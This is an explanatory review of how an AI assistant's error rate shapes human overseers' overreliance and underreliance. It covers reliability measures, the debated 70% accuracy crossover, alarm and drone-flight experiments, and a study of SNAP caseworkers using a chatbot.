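# How the error rate of an AI assistant shapes misuse and disuse by human overseers

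## What are misuse and disuse, and how is an assistant's error rate measured?

An automated assistant supplies an answer, a warning or a draft, and a human overseer decides whether to act on it and is responsible for that decision. The assistant may be as simple as a smoke alarm or as complex as a language model, which generates text in reply to a request. No assistant is always right, so an overseer can make two kinds of mistake. Misuse is following the assistant when it is wrong, or failing to check it when it was worth checking. Disuse is rejecting or ignoring the assistant when it is right.

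*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of misuse in which lawyers filed a brief with six citations to nonexistent cases, unaware that a language model had invented them.

Disuse is easier to identify in the laboratory than in most real cases. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports studies in which students viewed about 200 slides of army terrain for three-quarters of a second each. For each slide, they decided whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture and only then saw the answer of a computerised contrast detector. Afterwards they could earn cafeteria coupons for correct answers on ten randomly drawn slides, and had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Even among students who had just learned that the detector had done far better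 than they had, 81% chose their own.

### Where the terms come from

The vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley reviewed research on how people work with automation. By "use" they meant an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse was overreliance, which can end in poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse was neglect or underutilization, and they traced it most often to alarms that go off falsely. (They had a fourth term, abuse, for designers and managers who automate a function without regard for what this does to the people left working with it.)

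*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not step in when a navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course until it ran aground. The paper's example of disuse is operators in some paper mills who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' potential benefit. Lee and See also distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. An operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor substitute for a record of what overseers did.

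That record has to be kept case by case, because the overall share of advice an overseer accepts is a poor guide to the quality of the final decisions. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a small calculation. Suppose an assistant is right on 7 of 10 yes-or-no decisions and the overseer follows it on 7 of the 10. Every final decision is right if the overseer overrides the three wrong recommendations, but only four are right if the overseer overrides three correct ones instead. Final accuracy can thus range from 40% to 100% at the same level of agreement, and an overseer who cannot tell good advice from bad would average 58%.

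### Counting the assistant's errors

When an assistant can either raise an alert or stay silent, every case has one of four outcomes. If there is a problem, an alert is a hit and silence is a miss. If there is no problem, an alert is a false alarm and silence is a correct rejection.

Take 1,000 cases, of which 50 contain a problem. The assistant flags 90% of those 50 and 10% of the remaining 950.

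| | Problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 45 hits | 95 false alarms | 140 |
| Silence | 5 misses | 855 correct rejections | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of accuracy are ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all cases | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | 45 ÷ 50 = 90% |
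| False alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | 95 ÷ 950 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | 45 ÷ 140 = 32% |
| Negative predictive value | correct rejections ÷ (correct rejections + misses) | 855 ÷ 860 = 99.4% |

The error rate is one minus reliability, here 10%. About two in three of the assistant's alerts are false, but fewer than one in a hundred of its silences are. An overseer can therefore be correctly told that the assistant is 90% reliable and still find that most of its alerts are false, because the 90% figure covers alerts and silences together.

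The gap comes from rarity. Write *h* for the hit rate, *f* for the false alarm rate and *p* for the share of cases that contain a problem. The positive predictive value is then

*hp* ÷ (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If *p* falls from 5% to 1% and the assistant doesn't change, the share of alerts that are true falls from 32% to 8%. von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, give the standard medical example. With a hit rate of 80%, a false alarm rate of 10% and cancer in 1% of the women screened, only about 7% of positive mammograms are true. Physicians often get this wrong, and some mistake the hit rate for the predictive value. Parasuraman and Riley blamed many false alarms on designers setting alarms without accounting for how rare the condition is.

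Reliability can also make an assistant look better than it is. In the example, an assistant that never raised an alert would be right on 950 of 1,000 cases. Its reliability of 95% would be higher than that of the assistant in the table, although it would miss all 50 cases that needed an alert.

A language model may produce no alerts to count, only a page of text that is partly right, so someone must decide what counts as an error. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, defines a defect as anything the task's owner would send back, such as a wrong figure or a fabricated citation, and calls for an independent audit of the finished work by people who do not know whether an AI system helped with it. Establishing a low error rate takes many audits. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% of drafts are defective, an auditor needs 352 drafts in a row without a defect, all from the same kind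 of task. As a rule of thumb, the number of drafts needed is three divided by the rate.

### Counting the overseer's errors

Two rates describe what the overseer does with the output, and each has its own denominator:

- Over-reliance rate = wrong outputs the overseer followed ÷ all wrong outputs.
- Under-reliance rate = correct outputs the overseer rejected ÷ all correct outputs.

The denominators differ in size, and the better the assistant, the more they differ. The assistant in the example gives 100 wrong outputs and 900 correct ones. Imagine an overseer who catches 60 of the 100 errors, which sounds like useful work, but who also rejects one correct output in ten. That overseer ends with 40 + 90 = 130 wrong decisions. Accepting everything would have produced 100. With *r* for reliability, *o* for the over-reliance rate and *u* for the under-reliance rate, final accuracy on yes-or-no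 decisions is

*r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*).

The crossover point is the reliability at which people with an assistant do as well as people without one. It depends on how the overseers behave as well as on the assistant.

The same arithmetic applies to an early result. In another experiment with the terrain slides, students saw the detector's answer before giving their own, and the detector was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Dzindolet and colleagues estimated that the probability of a student error was 0.27 when the detector was wrong and 0.13 when it was right, and concluded that students were more prone to misuse than to disuse. That is correct about rates, but disuse could still cause more errors in total. If the same rates held for the detector that was right 90% of the time, then over 200 slides students would make about 5 errors on the 20 it got wrong and 23 on the 180 it got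 right.

A single combined score does not separate misuse from disuse. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which adding written explanations to an AI system's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. There was no sign that the explanations helped participants tell good advice from bad.

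### The two-step design

Even the separate rates have a weakness. When an overseer gives the same wrong answer as the assistant, the final answer alone doesn't show whether the overseer followed the assistant or made the same mistake unaided.

The usual remedy is to ask for an answer twice. Participants answer on their own, then see the advice, then give a final answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found some version of this design in 20. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, derived two measures from it:

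- Relative AI reliance = cases where the participant switched to correct advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the participant kept a correct first answer ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

Both measures leave out cases in which the participant's first answer agrees with the advice. If the participant and the assistant both answer "genuine" and the participant keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether the advice had any effect, because the final answer would have been the same whether the participant trusted the assistant completely or never looked at its advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes this restriction in its definition of the level of reliance, which is the probability that a person chooses the AI system's recommendation,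 given that it differs from the person's own.

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two common but cruder measures. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user moved to the system's answer. Neither measure considers who was right, so a user may score high with or without good judgement.

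Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people who judged whether hotel reviews were real or fake. The AI system was 86% accurate, but the researchers picked the reviews so that its advice was right on exactly half. In the group that received advice without explanations, participants who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 29.6% of the time when it was right (relative AI reliance) and kept their own answer 71.9% of the time when it was wrong (relative self-reliance). They therefore switched to wrong answers 28.1% of the time, almost as often as to right ones, which suggests that they were reluctant to switch and hardly distinguished good advice from bad. Their accuracy was 55.5% before advice and 53.9% after it. The researchers took the 71.9% as evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice, but high self-reliance is evidence of good judgement only when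 AI reliance is also high.

The two-step design has weaknesses. Schoeffer and colleagues point out that in many real jobs people do not give an independent answer before they see the assistant's output, and that people who have committed to an answer may anchor on it. A two-step experiment may therefore make overseers look more stubborn than they would be at work. The two-step measures also leave out cases where the overseer's first answer matches the assistant's, including those where both are wrong. The simple over-reliance rate counts these shared errors, which can do harm because an overseer whose wrong hunch is confirmed may stop looking for the right answer.

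### What a rational overseer would do

All these measures classify a decision by its outcome. If an overseer follows advice that had a 95% chance of being right and it turns out to be wrong, the decision counts as over-reliance even though the overseer didn't judge badly. A fair standard has to judge the decision by what the overseer could have known at the time.

Guo and colleagues describe a rational overseer who, on each case where they disagree with the assistant, follows its advice if it is more likely to be right than their own judgement, and otherwise keeps their first answer. Where some mistakes are more serious than others, the overseer compares expected payoffs instead of probabilities. Schemmer and colleagues observe that if the assistant's errors are random, with no pattern that anyone could notice, the best policy is to always follow an assistant that is better than the overseer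 on average and never follow one that is worse. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have a recognisable pattern.

The standard also separates two failings that the over-reliance rate combines. Suppose an overseer and an assistant disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The assistant is right on 80% of the 60 cases of a familiar type, but on only 30% of the 40 cases of an odd type. Always following it gives 60 correct decisions. Following it only on the familiar type gives 48 + 28 = 76, the best attainable. An overseer who follows it on 80 cases can get at most 68 right. Guo and colleagues call this shortfall of 8 reliance loss, which comes from following the assistant too often or too seldom. Another overseer follows it on 60 cases, the right number, but picks them at random and averages 52 correct decisions. This shortfall of 24 is all discrimination loss, which comes from following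 the assistant on the wrong cases, so telling this overseer to trust it less would not help.

Guo and colleagues use the distinction to explain two findings that seem to conflict. Teams of a person and an AI system often do better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, which suggests that people rely on the system too little. Yet researchers who analyse the same experiments often find that most of the loss in performance came from people accepting wrong advice.

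An overseer can often do something besides accept or reject, namely check. A check is worth making when the expected loss it avoids exceeds its cost. Lijo turns this into a threshold by treating a check as a search for a defect that may not be there. Let *q* be the assistant's error rate, *k* the average number of minutes it takes to find a defect that is present, *c* the cost in minutes of a defect that escapes, and *R* the cost of repairing one that the overseer catches. The first minute of checking finds a defect with probability of roughly *q* ÷ *k* and then saves *c* − *R* minutes. It pays for itself when

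*q* > *k* ÷ (*c* − *R*).

If finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10, and undoing the damage from one that escapes takes 600, the threshold is 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%. At an error rate of 10%, the best checking time is about 12 minutes per draft, and it shrinks as the assistant improves. Checking less as errors become rarer can therefore be rational. Complacency means checking less than the error rate and the stakes warrant. In Lijo's model, underestimating the error rate loses more time than overestimating it. At an error rate of 10%, an overseer who believes errors are ten times rarer than they are loses 33.5 minutes per draft, while one who believes they are ten times more common loses 7. The exact figures depend on his assumptions about how detection improves with time, but on any such curve, an overseer who underestimates the error rate never checks more or lets fewer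 defects through than one who has it right.

Whether a skipped check counts as misuse depends on whose loss is being calculated. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can hand a task to an AI system and choose how hard to verify the result. The worker weighs the effort against a personal stake in success, while the institution has its own stake and bears only part of the effort. In the model, even an unbiased worker who knows the error rate may skip checks that the institution would want. The institution would count this as misuse, though it is a reasonable choice given the worker's own stake and effort. A slight difference in skill at verifying can be enough to make a worker pass the output on unread instead of checking it.

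## How accurate must an assistant be before it helps?

The crossover point is the accuracy at which an assistant neither helps nor harms, and it usually lies somewhere between chance and perfect accuracy. The best-known estimate is 70%, from *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), in which Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon combined the results of earlier experiments on alarms and similar aids. Other researchers have since treated 70% as a cut-off and designed experiments around it, but the evidence for it is thin.

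### Wickens and Dixon's synthesis

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, a reanalysis for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describe how the synthesis worked. Wickens and Dixon accepted an experiment only if it met four conditions:

- Users could see all the raw data that the assistant had, so they could do the task without it.
- The experiment compared an imperfect assistant with an unaided baseline. Results for perfect assistants did not count.
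- The paper gave enough detail to calculate the assistant's reliability.
- Users had met the assistant's errors in training, or at least knew that it made some.

Sixteen studies qualified. Many tested several levels of reliability or measured several outcomes, such as errors and response times, so they supplied 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance. Most comparisons concerned the task the assistant supported, but some concerned other tasks participants had to do at the same time.

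Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison 1 if people did statistically significantly better with the assistant than without it, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference could have been chance. A few comparisons scored 2 or −2. For example, if people did significantly worse with an 80% reliable assistant than with none, and significantly worse again with a 60% reliable one, the 80% condition scored −1 and the 60% condition scored −2.

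They then fitted a straight line to predict the scores from reliability. Scores rose with reliability, and the line crossed zero at a reliability of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.77). Below that point, an assistant was more likely to lower performance than to raise it.

The weak part of this method is the scoring, because statistical significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. In the data that Rein and colleagues assembled, one assistant raised performance by 0.43 standard deviations, which was significant, while another raised it by 1.06, which was not. On Wickens and Dixon's scale, the smaller effect would score 1 and the larger one 0. Another problem is that only a study that tested several levels of reliability could score 2 or −2, however large its effects. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*,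 Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object to a similar practice in a review of situation awareness research that both scored and selected published results by their significance. Wickens and Dixon used significance only for scoring and kept the non-significant comparisons.

### The FAA's reanalysis

The FAA had a practical reason to repeat the exercise. Its Conflict Probe warns air traffic controllers up to 20 minutes ahead that two aircraft may come too close, but the warnings appeared only on a secondary screen. The agency was considering adding them to the main radar screen, but controllers generally believed that too many were false. A known crossover point would have given the agency a benchmark for the tool.

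Rein and colleagues kept the four conditions but applied them more strictly. They dropped several of the original studies, mostly because these had no comparable unaided baseline or had compared the baseline only with an average over several levels of reliability. Nine remained. They added three new ones, so the new analysis had 34 comparisons from 12 studies.

In place of the significance scores they used an effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between average performance with and without the assistant, divided by the standard deviation of performance. It is positive when the assistant helps. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. The line that best fitted the 34 comparisons was

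*d* = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64.

At the crossover point the assistant makes no difference (*d* = 0), so 7.11 × reliability = 4.64, and reliability is 0.65. Every ten percentage points of reliability add about 0.7 to *d*. The equation predicts a modest loss at 60% reliability (*d* = −0.37) and a very large gain at 90% (*d* = 1.76).

The individual results are widely scattered around this line. Reliability accounts for only 24% of the variation in effect sizes, and the rest must come from other things, such as the task, the participants and chance. To see how far the crossover might move, Rein and colleagues resampled their 34 comparisons a million times, with replacement, and fitted a line to each sample. The 95% confidence interval for the crossover ran from 0.39 to 0.72. At 0.39, an assistant would be less accurate than a coin toss on a yes-or-no task with evenly balanced cases. The interval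 is probably too narrow, because the resampling treated the comparisons as independent even though some experiments supplied four or more of them.

Two results from one visual search experiment influenced the fitted line especially strongly. Without them, the crossover fell to 0.62, and reliability accounted for just 13% of the variation.

The team also looked for a threshold in other measures of accuracy and found none. Neither the hit rate nor the positive predictive value was reliably related to the benefit. A higher false alarm rate seemed to go with a smaller benefit, but the trend reversed when the team removed four influential results. The result for positive predictive value disappointed the FAA, because the team thought controllers would find that measure easiest to understand.

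The two estimates, 0.70 and 0.65, come from different statistical methods, but they share nine studies and so rest on much the same evidence. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks.

### The evidence below 70%

Only two of the 12 studies found that an assistant made performance worse. They came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, in which participants flew a simulated aircraft or drone while doing other things. Rein and colleagues point out that without these two studies nobody could estimate a crossover from the data, because no assistant in the other 10 made performance worse.

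The same two studies supplied every comparison in which reliability was below 67%, so it is impossible to tell whether performance fell because the assistants were unreliable or because of something about those flying tasks. One of the studies also tested an assistant that was 80% reliable, and its effects were still slightly negative, though not significantly. That suggests the task contributed to the drop in performance.

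Wickens and Dixon's original set of 16 studies was slightly broader, and in five of them the aid made performance significantly worse. Rein and colleagues had to exclude three of those five because the studies had no direct comparison with an unaided baseline.

A selection of the comparisons, next to what the equation predicts for each, shows how loosely reliability and benefit go together.

| Reliability | Task | Participants | Predicted *d* | Observed *d* |
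|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Aircraft flight | Students | −0.37 | −2.37, −2.23, −1.01, 0.37 |
| 64% | Drone operation | Pilots and students | −0.09 | −0.78, −0.68, −0.43, −0.42 |
| 67% | Artificial visual search | Unknown | 0.12 | 2.89, 3.23 |
| 67% | Air traffic control | Certified controllers | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| 80% | Drone operation | Pilots and students | 1.05 | −0.33, −0.02 |
| 88% | Aircraft flight | Students | 1.62 | 0.00 |
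| 95% | Artificial detection | Students | 2.11 | 0.43, 0.50 |
| 95% | Artificial visual search | Students | 2.11 | 5.78, 6.46 |

Assistants that were right 67% of the time helped people greatly in a visual search task but barely helped air traffic controllers. An 88% reliable assistant made no difference to students flying a simulated aircraft. In a more recent experiment, caseworkers benefited from assistants that averaged below 70% accuracy.

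Part of the scatter arises because studies measured "reliability" differently. The 95% reliable assistant in the artificial detection task caught only 40% of the targets, and only 40% of its alerts were correct. Its 95% came mostly from correct rejections, which are cases where it stayed silent and there was no target. Rein and colleagues note that some studies counted no correct rejections, while in others these made up as much as 95% of all events. A reliability threshold is therefore hard to apply to a new assistant, because its designers would first have to decide which silences to count. The FAA team had this problem with its own tool, whose accuracy was far above the crossover by one way of counting and far below it by another.

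### How a poor assistant can be worse than none

In principle, an overseer who knew that an assistant was useless could ignore it and do as well as without it. If people do worse with the assistant, the cause must be how they respond to it. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) studied this in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* by recording where pilots looked.

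In their experiment, 39 student pilots each flew a simulated drone to a series of locations, inspected targets with its camera and searched for other targets along the way. They also had to watch gauges for system failures. Ten failures occurred, each lasting 30 seconds. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were 60% reliable. One of the imperfect alarms gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the other gave one false alarm and missed three failures. The pilots knew whether their alarm was perfect and, if not, which kind of error it tended to make.

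| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | 60%, mostly false alarms | 60%, mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures detected, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Failures detected, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time to failures, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Share of gaze on the gauges, low workload | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Other targets spotted, low workload | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |

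In the high-workload condition, failures occurred while the pilot was inspecting a target. Pilots without an alarm still caught 92% of these failures, while pilots with the alarm that mostly missed caught 58%. The most likely reason is that pilots busy with the camera still depended on the alarm instead of checking the gauges, although they knew it missed failures. This is an inference, because the researchers reported how pilots divided their gaze only for periods of low workload.

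The alarm that mostly gave false alarms hurt performance even more, for a different reason. It flagged nine of the ten failures, but its users caught only 42% of the failures that came at busy moments. When it sounded, they took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, while pilots with the perfect alarm took 4.5. They then spent several more seconds checking that the failure was real, so they could easily run out of the 30 seconds they had to respond.

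Losses can also appear in tasks that the assistant does not support. Pilots whose alarm missed failures got very little benefit from it, yet in quiet periods they looked at the gauges more than pilots who had no alarm (18.6% of the time against 13.0%). They also spotted fewer of the other targets (61% against 89%), though the differences in target detection between the groups were only marginally significant.

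The groups were small, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast between the two workloads is still hard to reconcile with a fixed accuracy threshold. Under low workload, every group caught every failure, and pilots with a 60% reliable alarm responded about twice as fast as pilots with none. Under high workload, the same alarm, still 60% reliable, was associated with a steep fall in detection.

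### An alarm at four levels of reliability

Most experiments on this question test only one or two imperfect assistants. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, tested four, and chose the two least accurate because they fall on either side of Wickens and Dixon's 70% accuracy threshold.

The participants were 65 engineering students, 13 in each of five groups. They worked on three equally important tasks at once in a flight simulation: holding a drifting cursor on a target with a joystick, pumping fuel between tanks, and watching four engine gauges. In each of three ten-minute blocks, 16 engine malfunctions occurred, and participants had ten seconds to notice each one and reset the gauge. One group had no aid. The other four had an alarm that signalled 11, 12, 14 or 15 of the 16 malfunctions, depending on the group, which the researchers call reliabilities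 of 68.75%, 75%, 87.5% and 93.75%. These figures are hit rates. Because there were no false alarms, a measure of reliability that also counted correct silences would be higher. Participants knew that the alarm was imperfect but not how often it failed.

| Alarm | Malfunctions detected by person and alarm together | Tracking error, first block | Tracking error, third block |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2% | 131.8 | 124.6 |
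| 68.75% | 90.7% | 117.6 | 126.9 |
| 75% | 92.5% | 136.1 | 126.8 |
| 87.5% | 93.3% | 144.6 | 127.6 |
| 93.75% | 95.8% | 137.8 | 129.6 |

Even the worst alarm raised detection by more than 17 percentage points. All four groups with alarms did significantly better than the unaided group, and they did not differ significantly from one another. There was no sign of a crossover near 70% on the gauges.

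Over the three blocks, participants with the worst alarm looked more and more at the gauges, as the unaided group did, and less at the tracking task. Their tracking got worse while every other group's improved, but they did not end up worse than the unaided group because they had started with the smallest error of all. With 13 people in a group, that early lead may have been partly luck, and some of the later decline may be a return to normal. The eye-tracking results are therefore better evidence that the alarm did harm than the tracking scores are.

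*Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, a conference paper by Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey on the same experiment, helps to explain both results. It reports that participants with the worst alarm caught about 75% of the malfunctions that the alarm missed. The unaided group caught 73% of all malfunctions, so participants with the worst alarm were watching the gauges about as well as people who had no alarm. The alarm's 11 detections out of 16, plus three-quarters of the remaining five, would give a detection rate of 92%, close to the 91% observed. Because participants kept watching the gauges themselves, the alarm could only add to what they caught, but it freed almost no attention for the other tasks.

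Onnasch and colleagues conclude that there is a critical level of accuracy, somewhere between 69% and 75%, below which people can keep up their performance only through disproportionate effort. They add that participants worked for just 30 minutes and that the extra effort might be hard to sustain for longer. This partly supports Wickens and Dixon but concerns a different threshold, since the accuracy at which an assistant stops saving effort may be well above the accuracy at which it starts to cause errors.

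The worst alarm here and the drone simulation's alarm whose errors were mostly misses each failed to signal about three malfunctions in ten. The alarm here raised detection from 73% to 91%. With the drone alarm, detection fell from 92% to 58% at busy moments. The drone pilots had a more demanding second task, and their alarm also gave a false alarm. They were also much better at the job unaided, so an alarm had less room to improve their detection and more room to worsen it.

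### Why the crossover moves

The formula for final accuracy on yes-or-no decisions makes the role of unaided skill explicit. Let *a* be the overseer's accuracy when working alone. With *r*, *o* and *u* again standing for reliability, the over-reliance rate and the under-reliance rate, the assistant helps when

*r*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *r*)(1 − *o*) > *a*.

As long as *o* is larger than *u*, this is the same as

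*r* > (*a* + *o* − 1) ÷ (*o* − *u*).

If overseers follow 60% of wrong outputs, reject 10% of correct ones, and are right 75% of the time on their own, an assistant must be right more than 70% of the time (0.35 ÷ 0.50) to improve their accuracy. That threshold drops to 40% if they are right only 60% of the time on their own, and rises to 90% if they are right 85% of the time. If they are right 90% of the time, even a perfect assistant only matches their unaided accuracy, because they would reject one in ten of its correct answers.

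The crossover also depends on how well overseers recognise errors. If the overseers who are right 75% of the time followed only 40% of wrong outputs instead of 60%, their crossover would fall from 70% to 50%. People change how often they follow right and wrong outputs as they get to know an assistant, so the formula cannot predict a crossover until someone has watched them work with it, and it gives no reason to treat 70% as a general threshold.

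Rein and colleagues warned against using their 65% figure as a standard because people differ in unaided skill. Most participants in their 12 studies were not experts in the task, so they had plenty of room to improve. Experienced air traffic controllers already perform at a high level, and the team conjectured that even an assistant with 80% or 90% reliability might harm their performance. In the one air traffic control study in their data, however, the assistant had almost no effect on certified controllers at 67% reliability and a moderate benefit at 75%.

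The FAA later tried to test this directly. Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016), in *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, recruited eight certified controllers, with an average of 26 years' experience, and planned to show them conflict warnings at five levels of reliability from 59.9% to 85.7%. A fault in the simulation applied the same default settings to every run, so they could not compare the levels. Those settings should have made the warnings less reliable than those of the tool already in service.

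Controllers still benefited from the warnings. The average time between a poor altitude instruction and its correction was less than half as long when the warnings appeared on the main radar screen as when they appeared only on the secondary screen, which busy controllers hardly used. However, observers noticed a slight tendency to react to the warnings instead of looking ahead for conflicts.

This result counts against the idea that skilled people need a very reliable assistant, but not decisively. In the version with improved algorithms, the main screen showed only the more serious red alerts, while most of the false alerts were yellow, so the alerts controllers saw there may have been more reliable than the overall figure suggests. The controllers also belonged to a national team that helps evaluate the software, so they knew it better than most controllers do.

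Workload can move the crossover in either direction. Busy people miss more when working alone, so an assistant has more to contribute, but they also have less time to check its output and are more exposed to its errors. In the drone simulation, the second effect was clearly stronger. The first might be stronger when the assistant's output can be checked at a glance.

The cost of checking can be decisive on its own. Suppose that doing a task from scratch takes *T* minutes and checking the assistant's version takes *V* minutes. Suppose also that the check always finds an error, and that a wrong version is worthless, so that the overseer has to start again. The average time with the assistant is *V* + (1 − *r*)*T*, which is less than *T* only when

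*r* > *V* ÷ *T*.

If a person needs 60 minutes to do a task and 15 minutes to check the assistant's answer, the assistant saves time when more than 25% of its answers are right. If the check takes 45 minutes, more than 75% have to be right. A programmer who can run a test in seconds and a lawyer who has to read every cited case may therefore need very different levels of reliability from the same assistant.

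### Is 70% a useful rule?

There is a case for keeping the number, because designers often have to decide whether to release an assistant without an experiment on their own users, and a rough guide may be better than none. Both syntheses found that more reliable assistants bring larger benefits, and this relationship remained when Rein and colleagues removed the most extreme results. The harm at 60% in the drone simulation and the extra effort at 68.75% in the alarm experiment both fit a warning against assistants that are wrong a third of the time or more. The warning is relevant in practice, since aviation systems that must predict uncertain events, such as what another pilot will do, may well have reliability as low as 60%, according to Wickens and colleagues.

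The rule is therefore reasonable as a warning, but it is a much weaker basis for concluding that an assistant above 70% is safe. The confidence intervals are wide, and the low end of the evidence depends on one group's flying tasks. The inclusion criteria also limit the figure to experiments in which users had the raw data in front of them and knew that the assistant made errors. Neither may be true of someone who reads a language model's summary instead of the document itself.

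Cohen's *d* also gives no extra weight to disastrous errors, because it compares average performance, such as mean response time or the share of targets found. An assistant could make people faster and more accurate on most cases while making them more likely to miss one that could kill someone. A safety standard would have to weigh the harm from those errors against the gains. It would also need a baseline measured without the assistant, in the same job, with the same kind of people and a realistic workload. For air traffic control, Rein and colleagues recommended simulations under these conditions instead of a threshold borrowed from the literature.

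The crossover is also a low bar, since it marks only the point at which people do better with the assistant than they would alone. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* reports an experiment in which participants made yes-or-no judgements with an assistant that gave its own judgement and an estimate of its certainty. The assistant would be right about 93% of the time if both kinds of case were equally common and it favoured neither. The researchers compared the results with several mathematical models of how two sources of information can be combined, from perfectly efficient to very inefficient. People with the assistant came close to the least efficient models, and used its advice much less efficiently than pairs of people used each other's. The researchers attributed this to strong disuse of the assistant.

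## Why do overseers leave correct advice unused?

When an assistant is accurate, disuse can cause more wrong decisions than misuse. An experiment with American caseworkers shows how large the effect of disuse can be, and laboratory studies of simpler judgements help explain it.

### The caseworker experiment

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) studied caseworkers at nonprofit organisations who help low-income households in Los Angeles apply for the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food-assistance scheme once known as food stamps. The caseworkers don't decide who qualifies. They may have to advise on a dozen programmes, so it is hard for them to become expert in any one.

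Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers each answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. One question was whether a particular client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Each question had four or five options, so guessing would score 20–25%. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average, and the researchers asked them not to look anything up.

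Thirty-one randomly chosen caseworkers saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each one. The researchers simulated the chatbot using answers they had collected from language models in advance. With help from SNAP experts, they chose the most helpful correct answer to each question and, where the models had produced one, the most plausible wrong answer. They set the chatbot's accuracy by varying how many of the 45 suggestions were wrong, using ten levels from 21 wrong (53% accuracy) to none (100%). The suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing them, and cited no policy documents.

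| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Their average score | Score if they had followed every suggestion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | 49.0% | | |
| Low (53–73%) | 26 | 57.1% | 63.1% | 6.0 points |
| Medium (80–93%) | 17 | 73.2% | 86.7% | 13.5 points |
| High (96–100%) | 51 | 76.3% | 97.9% | 21.6 points |

The last two columns are calculated from the number of caseworkers at each accuracy level. Caseworkers in all three bands did significantly better than those without a chatbot, and the average score across all 94 was 70.4%. A straight line fitted to the results reaches the unaided score at a chatbot accuracy of about 48%, so the crossover point was probably below every accuracy level in the experiment. It was low partly because the researchers built the questions from common errors in real SNAP cases, which lowered the unaided score.

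The suggestions saved almost no time. The median time per question averaged 37 seconds with a chatbot and 38 without. Caseworkers could skip the typing effect but did so on only 13% of questions. They also didn't have to write requests to the chatbot, which would take extra time in real use.

### The underreliance plateau

In the table, the chatbot's average accuracy rose by 24 percentage points between the low and medium bands, and the caseworkers' rose by 16. Between the medium and high bands, the chatbot's rose by another 11 points but the caseworkers' by only 3. Gosciak and colleagues call this pattern the "AI underreliance plateau", and define it as a state in which "human performance consistently falls below the quality of readily available AI help". Caseworkers' scores began to lag when the chatbot was about 80% accurate, and the gap was pronounced above 90%.

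The loss was largest on hard questions. Caseworkers with no chatbot got 22% of these right. With a perfect chatbot they got 65%, still 35 points below what they would have scored by copying every suggestion.

This range of accuracy matters in practice. The company Nava had built a real chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles and tested it in a 14-week pilot, during which use tended to decline, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. When the researchers gave that chatbot the questions from the experiment, it got 85% right, and 76% when the questions came without answer options, which is closer to how caseworkers would ask them.

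"Plateau" may be the wrong word, however, because the data do not establish that caseworkers stopped benefiting once the chatbot was good enough. In the paper's regressions, a straight line explains 45% of the variation in caseworkers' scores, with each extra point of chatbot accuracy adding 0.57 points to the score. A model with a separate average for each of the three bands explains 43%. The line predicts scores of 57%, 71% and 77% for the bands, close to the observed 57%, 73% and 76%. Only five to eight caseworkers were tested at each level below 96%, too few to tell a gentle slope from one that flattens.

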